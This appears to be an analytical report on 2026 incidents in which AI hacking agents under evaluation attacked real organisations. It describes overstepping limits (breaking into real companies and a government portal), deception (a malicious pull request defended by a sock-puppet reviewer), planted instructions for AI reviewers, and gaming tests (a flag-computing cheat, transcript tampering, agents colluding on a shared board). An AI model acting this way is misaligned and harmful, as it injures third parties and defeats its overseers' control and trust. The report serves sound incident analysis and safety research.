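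Some kinds of straying are also more likely to be discovered than others. An agent that publishes its operator's home directory will end up in a research report, but if an agent attacks the wrong company, the victim sees an ordinary intrusion and has no reason to suspect that the attacker meant to hit somebody else. These cases don't show how often criminals' agents stray, and the absence of wrong-victim attacks among them is very weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

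The failures in May are also a poor guide to what agents could do by the end of the year. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reports that attackers using Cairn, another free agent framework, did get into their targets autonomously. Dekel and Fakterman's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026) tracks further campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator with twelve agents who targeted organisations in eleven countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Somebody running that many agents probably makes few of their choices in advance, so even complete logs might not show whether an agent had attacked a target its operator would have ruled out.

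## Test networks that were connected to real companies

Laboratories can tell much more easily than a criminal's victims whether an agent strayed from its task, because they know which machines it was supposed to attack and they keep its transcript. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations. All of these tests came from Irregular, a firm that builds simulated networks and hacking exercises for AI developers. The exercises should have been sealed off from the internet, but the agents could reach it.

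Nobody had authorised attacks on these organisations, so the break-ins were off-target actions. It is harder to tell what the agents believed they were attacking. An agent that mistakes a real company for part of the test has made a different mistake from one that notices the company is real and continues the attack.

### The faults in the exercises

The agents were working on capture-the-flag exercises, each with a fictional scenario and a flag to retrieve. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario in which the agent helps a malicious employee access a company's production database. The instructions gave the company's name and the internal addresses where the agent would find it.

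Irregular had made up the name, but it matched a real domain. The firm normally checks for such matches but missed this one. The exercise also had a live internet connection, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but had not told it which systems were in scope or limited where it could look for the flag.

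### How the companies found out

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. On 27 July it told Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the incidents. It could not reach the third at first.

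The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then ran an automated search over about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. The runs involved each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which would have been plenty of time for somebody to step in.

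In its statement of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) describes a model that broke into a real website because the domain matched the fictional target's name. The model then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. OpenAI heard about the attack from Irregular on 29 July but doesn't say when it happened, so readers can't tell how long it went unnoticed. The same statement covers a separate UK government test that deliberately gave its agents internet access.

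Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. Meta told the press that a model had exploited a weakness in a third-party service after a misconfiguration by Irregular, and promised a full retrospective, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about the company's own containment and real-time detection, and about how it decides to weaken a model's safeguards for a test.

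The number of incidents is unclear. Irregular gives no total and traces the publicly reported cases to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The Record also faults Irregular for not saying whether anyone had told the victims, but Irregular's post, at least as it now stands, says that the company made sure they were notified.

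OpenAI says its model mistook the real site for part of the exercise but quotes none of the model's reasoning, so nearly all the evidence about what the agents believed comes from Anthropic.

### An agent that knew the company was real

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it spent about 1,800 actions attacking the right target without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the records of several hundred users, read chat histories and deleted an account. Four runs attacked this business.

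In all four cases, Claude's reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and so wrongly believed it had permission to attack.

Anthropic tested this reading by pausing copies of the transcript and asking Claude questions. Claude answered 89% of the time that the business was a real operating company, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. But when Anthropic asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, Claude answered every time that it did not. Claude seems never to have examined its assumption that it was authorised until Anthropic asked about it.

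Answers like these can depend on the question's wording, so Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. This shows which facts change the model's behavior.

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Replays in which Claude acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
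| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The agent changed its behavior when given a clear prohibition, but not when given more proof that the company was real. A list of permitted targets in the prompt would probably have been enough for this agent.

### An agent that explained the evidence away

While attacking a different fictional company, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for its target to install it. It needed more than a thousand actions to get an account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that inspect new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which Claude used to get into that company's live database.

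Early in the run, Claude wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took to be staged. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, Claude took them for scripted actors.

This looks like an honest mistake, and in July Anthropic treated it as one. By September the company had changed its mind. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and gave several reasons:

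- Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, by itself, to other copies of Mythos 5. They judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, Claude's reasoning clearly labelled only about 1% that way.
- Soon after Claude committed itself to the plan, up to 88% of its answers to Anthropic's questions acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share was near zero by the time it published the package, though nothing it had met in between was good evidence of a simulation.
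- Claude acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its answer was a private note, and in 13% otherwise.
- At the point where Claude was about to commit, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. Claude then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead at much the same rate, roughly 45%.

The last result is the strongest evidence, because it measures what the model did as well as what it wrote. But it doesn't show that Claude was indifferent to real harm. Claude seems to have gone ahead because it still had some doubt that the machine was on the real internet. When Anthropic inserted a line stating plainly that the machine was live on the public internet, Claude never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

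There is also no good evidence that Claude was lying. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity with tools that try to put that activity into words. For 19% of the actions where Claude called its environment simulated, the tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive. Claude's reasoning was biased, but it is unclear whether Claude was aware of that.

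### Two agents that had lost their targets

In the third incident, an unreleased research model was working on its exercise as intended when the target machine shut down automatically, 24 hours after it had started. The model looked for the machine, reached the internet, and used about 50,000 tokens to test whether it was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It assumed the machines around its old target were part of other contestants' exercises, attacked several and got into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

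In July Anthropic presented this as the behaviour it most wanted to see, but it was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later, since a small chance of stopping adds up over hundreds of actions, but only if each decision is fairly independent of the one before. The model was also quite willing to quit. When Anthropic added an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns in every replay that began where the target disappeared.

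In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised this and tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented it. It tried to end the run seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine, changed settings and read one person's private information. It continued until it ran out of tokens.

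This agent never called its surroundings simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines as part of the exercise. At one point it wrote that they were probably not part of its challenge and might be random machines in the cloud. Seven actions later it wondered whether another machine was somebody's server and whether it could log in. This comes closer than anything else Anthropic quotes to an agent that suspects it is attacking a stranger and continues. But such doubts appear in only 1% of the passages, and Anthropic has studied this run less closely than the others.

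### Why the result does not show what the agent believed

Suppose the tester working for the garden centres gets a report that the agent has logged in as administrator, with a list of customers attached. The tester checks the address and finds that it belongs to another shop with almost the same name. The agent might have taken that shop for a copy built for the test, assumed that the client owned it, or known that it belonged to a stranger and broken in anyway. The login and the customer list would be identical in each case, so the tester couldn't use them to tell which had happened. A tester who didn't check the address wouldn't learn that the agent had attacked the wrong shop.

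The tester needs to know why the agent entered a real company's network, because the remedies differ. An agent that assumes it has permission needs a list of permitted targets. An agent that thinks everything is a simulation needs correct information about where it is, and Anthropic had given its agents false information. If the agent would have entered the network anyway, better instructions won't help much, and the tester has to block its access.

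The transcript helps, but Anthropic had the transcripts in July and still misjudged Mythos 5. Anthropic later tried an automated monitor on the same run. It flagged about 1% of the actions when its input included Claude's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning, because Claude's talk of a simulation had led it to classify the actions as harmless. To learn more, Anthropic had to change the evidence and rerun the model, which a customer who has only a report cannot do.

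### Faulty networks or misbehaving agents

Irregular does not think the name-collision case reveals anything notable about any particular model. The real site lacked common protections, so most leading models could easily exploit it. Such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations. In July, Anthropic similarly called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

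The developers had ordered the agents to attack something and told them they could not reach the internet, which was untrue. An agent that trusts its handler would start out believing whatever it can reach is part of the exercise. Anthropic still thinks none of the incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network.

But the victim's poor security explains only why the break-in succeeded, not why the agent attempted it. Irregular's low rate isn't very reassuring either, since in most runs the agent never encountered a real company. Once Opus 4.7 had found a real company, it acted against that company in about two thirds of replays.

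The blogger thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, replies that the important failure is one of alignment, because an agent fails as soon as it tries to hack something it should know is real, whether or not it gets in. He thinks Claude should have realised where it was and alerted Anthropic, but he also blames the infrastructure and the lack of monitoring. The security company Sophos warns anyone who hires such an agent that permission to attack one target does not limit where the agent goes, and that it may end up attacking the customer's suppliers.

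Anthropic has since mostly come round to this view. At the end of August it blamed "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", in a post quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The alignment issues were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This admission makes Anthropic's own product look worse, as did its admission about the false reports in the espionage case.

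The best evidence that behaviour depends on the model comes from putting different models in the same position. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 transcript from the point where the agent discovered the real company. Opus 4.7 held back on its next turn in about 17% of replays, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in about 82%. The network and the prompt were the same, so the difference came from the models. Newer models did not always do better, however. When the research model's transcript was replayed from the point where that model began attacking its neighbours, the newer Opus 5 almost never held back.

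Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that the agent could solve only by going out of scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to apply to real networks, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct.

### The Medicare website

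Another case, which did not involve Irregular, came to light in September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises because its models "accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation in June. The Australian government said that an agent had hacked its Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

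The OpenAI agent that hacked a government health portal was doing health research, according to officials cited in Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Nobody had told it to attack anything, so it can't have mistaken the portal for a target in a hacking exercise. The case is evidence that agents may break into systems during ordinary work, but it offers little evidence of how a hacking agent confuses one target with another. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website, which can be right only if it excludes attacks that people ordered.

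The delay was similar to those in the Irregular cases. The agent got into the Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI found out in mid-August, while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face break-in. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in, by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

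## Attacks on real people during a UK government test

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the agents in a test run by the UK's AISI attacked software developers who had nothing to do with the test. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so they could reach outsiders without a network fault. AISI noticed what they were doing within about three days, whereas OpenAI took two months to notice the Medicare portal incident.

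### What AISI ran and what it counted

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with one it already used. It did 122 runs with seven models across the two ranges. The agents worked in virtual machines that kept them away from AISI's other systems. AISI gave them internet access because they needed it to download tools and because a capable human attacker would have it too. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

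AISI counted 19 actions on the live internet that it calls unsanctioned, which agents took in 10 of the runs. Nine of the 10 runs were Mythos 5's, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
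| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

These shares aren't fair estimates of how often each model strays, because some runs didn't start afresh. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* adds that one agent wrote rules for the others, asking them to share any solutions and avoid using up their common limit.

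An agent that finds a working account with instructions attached can stray much more easily than one that has to create the account itself. Mythos 5's nine runs could therefore reflect nine separate decisions to go outside the test, or a few such decisions and several agents that followed. The one run by GPT-5.6 Sol is ambiguous in the same way. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports OpenAI as saying that one of the model's two actions was to use a GitHub access token that another agent had left behind.

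The zeros in the table are weak evidence too. If the 44 runs were split evenly among the other five models, each had about nine. A model that strayed as often as Mythos 5 would have no incidents in nine independent runs about one time in eight.

### The attack on myNetwork

One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single line of activity. It first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then decided that a machine in the range was getting software from GitHub, and searched there for a project to attack.

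The agent settled on a real project called myNetwork. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, it linked the project to the range because the developer's email address used a domain that the agent had also seen in the range's network records. The domain belonged to an email provider, so people with no connection to each other could have addresses there.

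The agent opened a GitHub account and submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. It presented the change as a fix for a crash and hid malicious code in it. It also emailed two developers under invented names and planted instructions in a bug report for the developers' AI coding tools to follow. It then left a fake automated notice for the next AI agent, stating that the change had been approved.

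Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. According to the timeline in AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, the agent replied, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." It then posted from a second account, posing as a user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. A summary of its reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so that the second would look independent. The agent also used the first account to thank the second for the "independent verification".

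Demir told Reuters that he thought both accounts belonged to people and began to doubt himself. He ran the code in his own sandbox, which briefly gave the agent access to it, and confirmed that he had been right. When denial did not work, the agent said instead that the malicious code was left over by accident from private testing. According to XenoSpectrum, the agent then tried to add malicious code again while appearing to correct the mistake. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

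These actions were off-target, and the agent lied to the people it was attacking. It did not need to deceive AISI, because nobody there was watching. Anyone who opened the transcript could have read the plan for the second account in the agent's reasoning.

### How well AISI's explanations hold up

AISI mainly explains the behavior as persistence. The agent had a hard task and kept trying new approaches, some of which involved deceiving people. The record fits this explanation, since the agent didn't give up even after a public accusation of spreading malware. But persistence only explains why a stuck agent looks for another approach, not why it accepts one that goes through a stranger's computer.

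Other models that got just as stuck often refused to deliver malicious code to people outside the challenge. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's follow-up experiments. AISI put eight models into 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting from a summary of failed attempts. It measured how often each model tried to deliver such code and recorded the reasons models gave for holding back.

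| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

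All eight models frequently investigated an outside target, so this is normal behaviour for a stuck agent. Mythos 5 went on to attack unusually often, and when it didn't, it was usually because something blocked it. Obstacles also usually stopped GPT-5.5, so its record of zero attacks may be due more to a lack of skill than to restraint. Opus 4.8's attack figure may be too low, because it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

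The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs that someone was testing its alignment (whether it would behave as intended), while the newer models did so much more often. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more freely than it would on a real network, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

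AISI's second explanation is that it mistakenly gave some agents on the new, harder range the prompt written for the old one. In those runs, the prompt barred agents from the part of the network they needed to cross, so an agent that obeyed could not solve the challenge. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards "more transgressive" solutions.

Mythos 5 had the wrong instructions in 10 runs, and in 7 of them it tried the forbidden part of the range. This count is separate from the 10 runs with action on the internet. These attempts harmed nobody, and an agent that suspected a mistake in its instructions would have been right, but they still broke a stated limit. The agent could have pointed out the contradiction and stopped.

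The wrong prompt cannot explain all of the attacks on outsiders. AISI says the agent also strayed in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Its post doesn't give the number of these runs. Comparing how often the agent strayed with the right prompt and with the wrong one would show how much the mistake mattered.

All 19 actions depended on open internet access. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network at all, and found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were also off. That slightly overstates the case, because the agents in the other 112 runs also had internet access, and AISI found no unsanctioned action in any of them.

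Still, internet access was the cause AISI could most easily have removed. The agents needed it to download tools, but they did not need to open accounts or email people. AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It says it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

AISI also points out that it never told the agents to keep their attacks off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. AISI writes that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

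Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments allow a rough test of whether a prohibition would have helped. When a run grows too long, the harness has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. The clarifications included statements that the developers were not authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

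So a direct order made a large difference but did not always work, while a statement of scope made no difference. An order from the handler might work better than one in the agent's own notes. A note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 in all of Anthropic's replays of its chat-application incident, though that was a different model. But the limits that Mythos 5 ignored in 7 of 10 runs also came from the handler, in the prompt.

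The wrong prompt and the missing prohibition probably made the attacks more likely, and the internet connection made them possible. None of the three explains why Mythos 5 behaved differently from a model that gets stuck and leaves strangers alone.

### Whether the agent thought the people were real

During the run, Mythos 5 called the developers "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. In August, AISI said the evidence about what the agent understood was mixed. At some points the agent's reasoning suggested that it knew it was acting in the real world, and at others that it thought it was still inside the test.

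The agent's summaries may have contributed to the mistake. Mythos 5 used words like "persona" and "sim" in them, and after each summary it would have read those words as settled fact. But Mythos 5 still attacked in experiments where Järviniemi and colleagues had replaced the misleading words beforehand.

The researchers also asked the model directly. After about four of the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its conduct did not change. Other models showed a similar gap between their answers and actions. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap nearly disappeared for several of those models but remained for Mythos 5.

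When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were poor. In 90% of its answers, it took a project file with instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI agent, but many human programmers keep such a file. In about a third of its answers, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the people it was attacking had to be part of it. That argument is circular because it assumes the attack was the intended solution.

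The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all in favour of the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5's confidence in this conclusion also rose as the attack went on. A second model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 of these runs. It judged that the evidence pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and towards a link in only one.

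Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it finish the task without judging its own actions to be wrong. Anthropic had reached a similar view of Mythos 5 after studying the malicious Python package. The AISI researchers add that less capable Anthropic models made fewer invalid arguments, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

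In the agent's defence, a hacking exercise might well contain invented characters, and the maintainer in the follow-up experiments was simulated. But Mythos 5 seldom seems to have noticed anything artificial about those experiments, since it considered whether the results of its commands were fake in only 9% of the runs.

The evidence does not establish that the agent knew it was attacking real people. A direct question may prompt a model to consider something it otherwise would not have. Among the runs in which models carried on attacking, the share with any reasoning about harm to real people ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model, so in many runs the agent may not have considered such harm at all. The fake reviewer does not settle what the agent believed either, because the agent would have needed the same trick to fool a scripted character.

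Even an apparent refusal in a transcript is poor evidence that the agent had second thoughts, though a handler might easily read it that way. The transcript of the real run contains one, in a summary of the agent's reasoning, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it came from a separate model that writes the summaries. When they recreated the incident, they found such refusals in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model tested.

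### How AISI found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and found the pull request. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. SC Media reports that AISI also suspended access to four models across the organisation.

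The response was fast, but the alert was lucky. It came from general monitoring of AISI's network, and no monitoring covered such conduct in the test itself. If GitHub had let the agent open its accounts without trouble, the agent might never have used Tor, and an attack over ordinary connections could have gone on for longer.

Demir almost certainly raised the alarm before AISI did, because the argument that followed his warning could hardly have fit into the hour between the alert and the shutdown. But he thought he was arguing with people, and had no way of knowing that a British government body was responsible for them. The main attack had probably ended before the shutdown, since according to XenoSpectrum that run continued until the agent used up its token allowance.

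AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which, according to NSFOCUS, contained more than 212,000 messages. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. It found no evidence of real harm, though it admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

According to XenoSpectrum's summary, Anthropic's assessment in October added detail about the other eight Mythos 5 runs. In five of them, the agent expected an AI to review its code and tried to embed instructions for the reviewer. One or more of the agents also published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's GitHub account.

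In six of the eight runs, the agent repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. This appears to contradict AISI's statement in August that no agent had attacked its systems, unless AISI counts that computer as part of the test.

Anthropic rated this incident about as serious as the one with the Python package. However, it thought this agent had strayed somewhat less from its task, because the agent had tried permitted methods first. Anthropic also noted that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

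Both assessments come from organisations with a stake in the findings, because AISI designed the test and Anthropic made the model. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, the independent evaluator, review the incident, but the two had not yet agreed on the scope. By the time AISI published its follow-up experiments in October, it was giving METR the transcripts and access needed for that review.

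## How OpenAI's test agents came to break into Hugging Face

During AISI's test, some agents used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left on GitHub. About two weeks before, far more agents had made contact with one another in a test at OpenAI. Between 7 and 13 July 2026, roughly 1,200 of them traded advice on a message board that nobody had meant them to have, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

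### The task and its limits

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking exercises. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) builds each exercise from a real flaw that the software's developers had already fixed. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Often the input only crashes the program. The agent has to turn the crash into control of the program and use that control to read a flag it could not otherwise access.

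The agent also has to use the flaw it was given. An agent that gets the flag through another weakness may be very capable, but its success doesn't show how dangerous the specified flaw is. Wang and colleagues therefore had a second AI agent read the transcript of every run that produced a flag and reject runs that had used the wrong flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted.

Wang and colleagues did not have a working attack for every flaw, and they acknowledge that some exercises may have no solution because the flaw cannot be exploited. METR attributes to them an estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the flaws. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped early. That answer is correct when the exercise is impossible, but it earns no points.

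OpenAI ran the exercises in containers that it meant to keep off the internet and separate from one another. The agents could download software packages from an internal server running Artifactory, a commercial program for storing them. OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. It had also switched off its cyber classifiers.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and many ran for several days, whereas Wang and colleagues had mostly allowed theirs two hours. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR estimates that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

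### From an unsolvable task to a message board

The agent that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its exercise. It first explored the package server, one of the few systems it could reach, hoping to find code or other information that would help it cheat. About seven hours after discovering that it could create folders there, it had concluded that the flaw in its exercise could not give it the flag, because the program discarded the only data the flaw affected. It could have reported this and stopped, but it looked for help instead.

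The server did not keep its users apart, so agents could see which packages others had fetched. PHASEONE10841 had already noticed that many other agents were working in parallel, and it realised it could leave text where they would see it. On the evening of 8 July it posted a request for ideas.

Other agents were searching the same server, many because they had impossible exercises too, and they soon found the message. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some agents had started a different board on the server about five hours earlier, but it never became as popular.

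These models had done something similar before. According to OpenAI, agents in training had been leaving one another notes on the package server since May, when one of them needed a file it could not get and asked whether any other agent had it. OpenAI trained the research model during this period. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the server because agents had taken control of it and overloaded it, so the agents of 8 July started with no notes from earlier agents.

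By the time the attack ended, the board held more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents had invented mailboxes, as well as commands such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared work. On the last day, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. But the agents often coordinated poorly. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

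OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them used the board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so they don't show how many of the others also had impossible exercises and gave up.

### A working cheat that the agents did not trust

Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any exercise without breaking into anything. Another agent, which had got the real flag from its target, later confirmed that the calculation gave the same flag. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents had this universal cheat within four hours.

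The agents did not think they could use the flags they had calculated. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second model to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. But OpenAI had not set up that check. According to METR, any agent could have got a perfect score just by submitting its calculated flag.

So the agents tried to get past a check that did not exist. An agent that had already seen its calculated flag considered itself "poisoned", because a judge reading the transcript from the beginning would see the flag before any break-in. The agents wanted to stage a convincing break-in, and poisoned agents also wanted to remove the earlier evidence.

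A second agent, given the same exercise as PHASEONE10841, became the main organiser of this work. METR prints its name as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the rest. It had a much larger budget than PHASEONE10841, took over its predecessor's notes, and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents it directed tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter their own transcripts, and tamper with the scoring. They made small changes to some transcripts, but by 13 July they had not found a general way past the judge they imagined.

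Some experiments could ruin the run of the agent that tried them, so organisers recruited agents that were poisoned or had little budget left. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had no score to lose and that the information it would gain "saves hundreds". Another agent volunteered to force its own container to restart and never posted again.

The agents' mistake was reasonable, since OpenAI's instructions had told them that other approaches would fail. If they had known how the scorer worked, many would probably have submitted their calculated flags and finished. OpenAI would then have had many fabricated results, and perhaps have overestimated what its models could do, but the agents would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. METR did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, so some agents may in fact have used the cheat and received full marks.

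### Other people's accounts and the attack

The agents turned to Hugging Face because it stores many of the datasets that AI researchers use. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset there. It contained another model's runs on CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many exercises with ExploitGym. The agent asked the board whether anybody had a Hugging Face login.

By this time agents had reached the public internet by exploiting weaknesses in the package server. On the way to Hugging Face, they also used what belonged to several outsiders:

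- **A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.** The customer was running a CyberGym application, which the agents broke into on 9 July. It gave them a more convenient connection to the internet, and they later launched parts of the attack from it. Modal says that its own platform was not compromised.
- **A user of a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1.** Agents found this user's login in a public archive. They kept files, stolen credentials and attack code in the account from 9 to 13 July.
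- **Hugging Face users.** On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

The owners of these credentials had exposed them, presumably by accident, but had not given anyone permission to use them. Every use was therefore off-target, even when the agents were only looking for a place to store files. Some agents also applied for access to private datasets in the ordinary way, and a few dataset owners approved.

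The attack itself took about two and a half days.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server opens a malicious dataset, which an agent uploaded three minutes earlier, and discloses its own files |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the attack's main organisers |
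| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

Before the first of these steps, roughly 20% of the agents on the board had taken some part in the effort against Hugging Face. After an agent reproduced the method and posted it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined. METR counts 533 agents that were active on the board at this stage and had been there for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

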